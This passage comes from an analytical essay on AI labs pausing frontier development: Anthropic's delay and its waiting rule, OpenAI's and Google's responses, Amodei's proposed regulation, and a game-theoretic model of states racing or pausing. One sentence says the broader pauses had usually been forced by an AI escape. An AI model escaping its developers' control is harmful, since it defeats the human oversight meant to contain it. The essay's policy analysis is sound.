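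No outsider can check how long the delay is, because only Anthropic knew the original starting date and it will decide for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time to refine them, as it might have done anyway. A third replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The delay has some independent support, because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in its October stock market filing, and a company can be sued for misleading investors there.

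Investors did not seem alarmed. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding about $260 billion to the company's value. The rise does not prove that the delay cost shareholders nothing, because index funds had to buy the shares that day as a major index added them, and careful investors had known about a delay since October.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable, though it can use it for safety research at once. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Suppose a new model would speed up research by a fraction g, and the company waits D days before using it. It needs about

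D × g / (1 + g)

days at the faster speed to make up the lost work. If g is 20%, a 14-day wait costs a little over two days and a 90-day wait costs 15. If a new model doubled the speed of research, the costs would be 7 and 45 days. The rule is therefore cheap now and would cost more as AI did more of the work, which is what Amodei intends, since he fears a loop in which each model quickly builds a better one.

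Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, and Lotz reports that they also called for shared safety standards. But they thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and they announced no new halt.

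Google does not seem to have paused. It has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. Google says the latest, released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding ability. Google must have begun developing these models before its rivals paused in the autumn, so the pauses did not prompt the work. The pauses may still have helped Google win customers, but nobody has published figures that would show this.

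### How much the companies gave up

OpenAI stopped training its best models and Anthropic postponed the start of its next one, so large payoffs do not make restraint impossible. Anthropic's delay is the better example because the company says it was not responding to an incident. It also waited during the weeks around its listing, when executives usually want to show rapid progress.

Each company decided for itself to stop and could start again whenever it liked, so none was keeping a promise, which is what the argument was about. Stopping for six weeks because it seems wise doesn't show that a company would keep a promise to stop for two years, especially if it changed its mind after the first month. The people who decide when a pause ends also work for the company that falls behind during it, just as Anthropic's own staff had to judge whether its models had crossed a threshold.

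The pauses were also what one would expect given the payoffs. The known ones lasted weeks and covered models the companies could not yet sell, while the companies kept earning money from their other models. An escape had usually forced the broader ones. Nobody withdrew a profitable model, gave up a generation of models, or stopped long enough for a rival to catch up.

But a short pause may still be sincere. A company that wanted only to fix a security problem would stop until it was fixed, which might well take six weeks. The companies' own statements are better evidence that competition limits restraint. The July signers said that competitive pressure kept companies from slowing down alone, and Anthropic gave the same reason in February when it dropped its promise to pause. I think we should believe them on this point, although a company also has an interest in blaming its rivals for decisions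 it would have made anyway.

A longer delay with a fixed end would test them better, particularly if an outsider decided when it was over. Anthropic will face a small version of that test in January if its rivals have released better models by then and its security work is unfinished.

### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find this out or why it would then stop. In an earlier interview, Amodei said that investors with trillions of dollars would oppose even slight restraint.

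He is hardly more confident about voluntary slowdowns. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants Congress to require what Anthropic has begun to do by choice. His November essay sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules to pace the frontier. Ortutay explains that the pacing rules would let the government block the training or release of models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. In June he had argued that officials should be able to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

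A law would change most of the terms in the decision rule. Inspectors would make detection more likely, and fines would give L a definite size. A company that obeyed would lose less to its American rivals, since the law would slow them too. Companies would also no longer need a private agreement that might break antitrust law.

The law could fail in other ways. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had thought hard about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials with power over it. He also complained, according to Freedom Bunker, that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out newcomers. thezvi worries that companies could satisfy required tests and reports without becoming safer. An American law also would not bind Chinese companies, so Congress would have to decide whether slowing American companies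 was in the country's interest.

### When a halt serves a country's own interest

The usual answer is that each country should keep going whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a model of two states trying to build superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth less, depending on how much the winner can dominate the loser. In a catastrophe both states lose C, which can be greater than 1 because extinction would be worse than defeat.

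Their key condition is that C must be large enough to outweigh what a state expects to gain by racing. A simplified version, which leaves out much of their model, shows how it works. Let a be what a state expects if both pause, and b what it expects if it races alone and avoids catastrophe. It prefers to pause when

a > 0.85b − 0.15C, or C > (0.85b − a) / 0.15.

Suppose two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if both pause, and a state that races alone has a 90% chance if nothing goes wrong. If the loser gets nothing, a is 0.5, b is 0.9, and a state should pause if it thinks catastrophe would be at least 1.8 times as bad as victory would be good. If the loser gets 0.3 times as much as the winner, because it shares in the new medicines and wealth, the threshold falls to about 0.9.

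The full model has four possible outcomes, depending on C and on how far ahead one state is:

- If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
- If both fear it too little, they race, even if they know that the race may end in ruin.
- In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but would race if it expected the other to race.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the one behind races to catch up.

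A pledge between states could help most in the third case, where each state wants to keep it as long as the other does. In the second case, a state would do better by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely when the two states are close to equal, and that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive.

The researchers think that the conditions for a mutual pause are rare now but becoming more common as experts and the public grow more worried. Their model has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The model also treats each state as a single actor with one set of interests. Real governments listen to companies that would lose money from a pause, and they act on how dangerous they believe AI to be, which may differ from the true risk.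 Each government would also need a way to check that the other had stopped. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which may be close enough for both governments to prefer racing.
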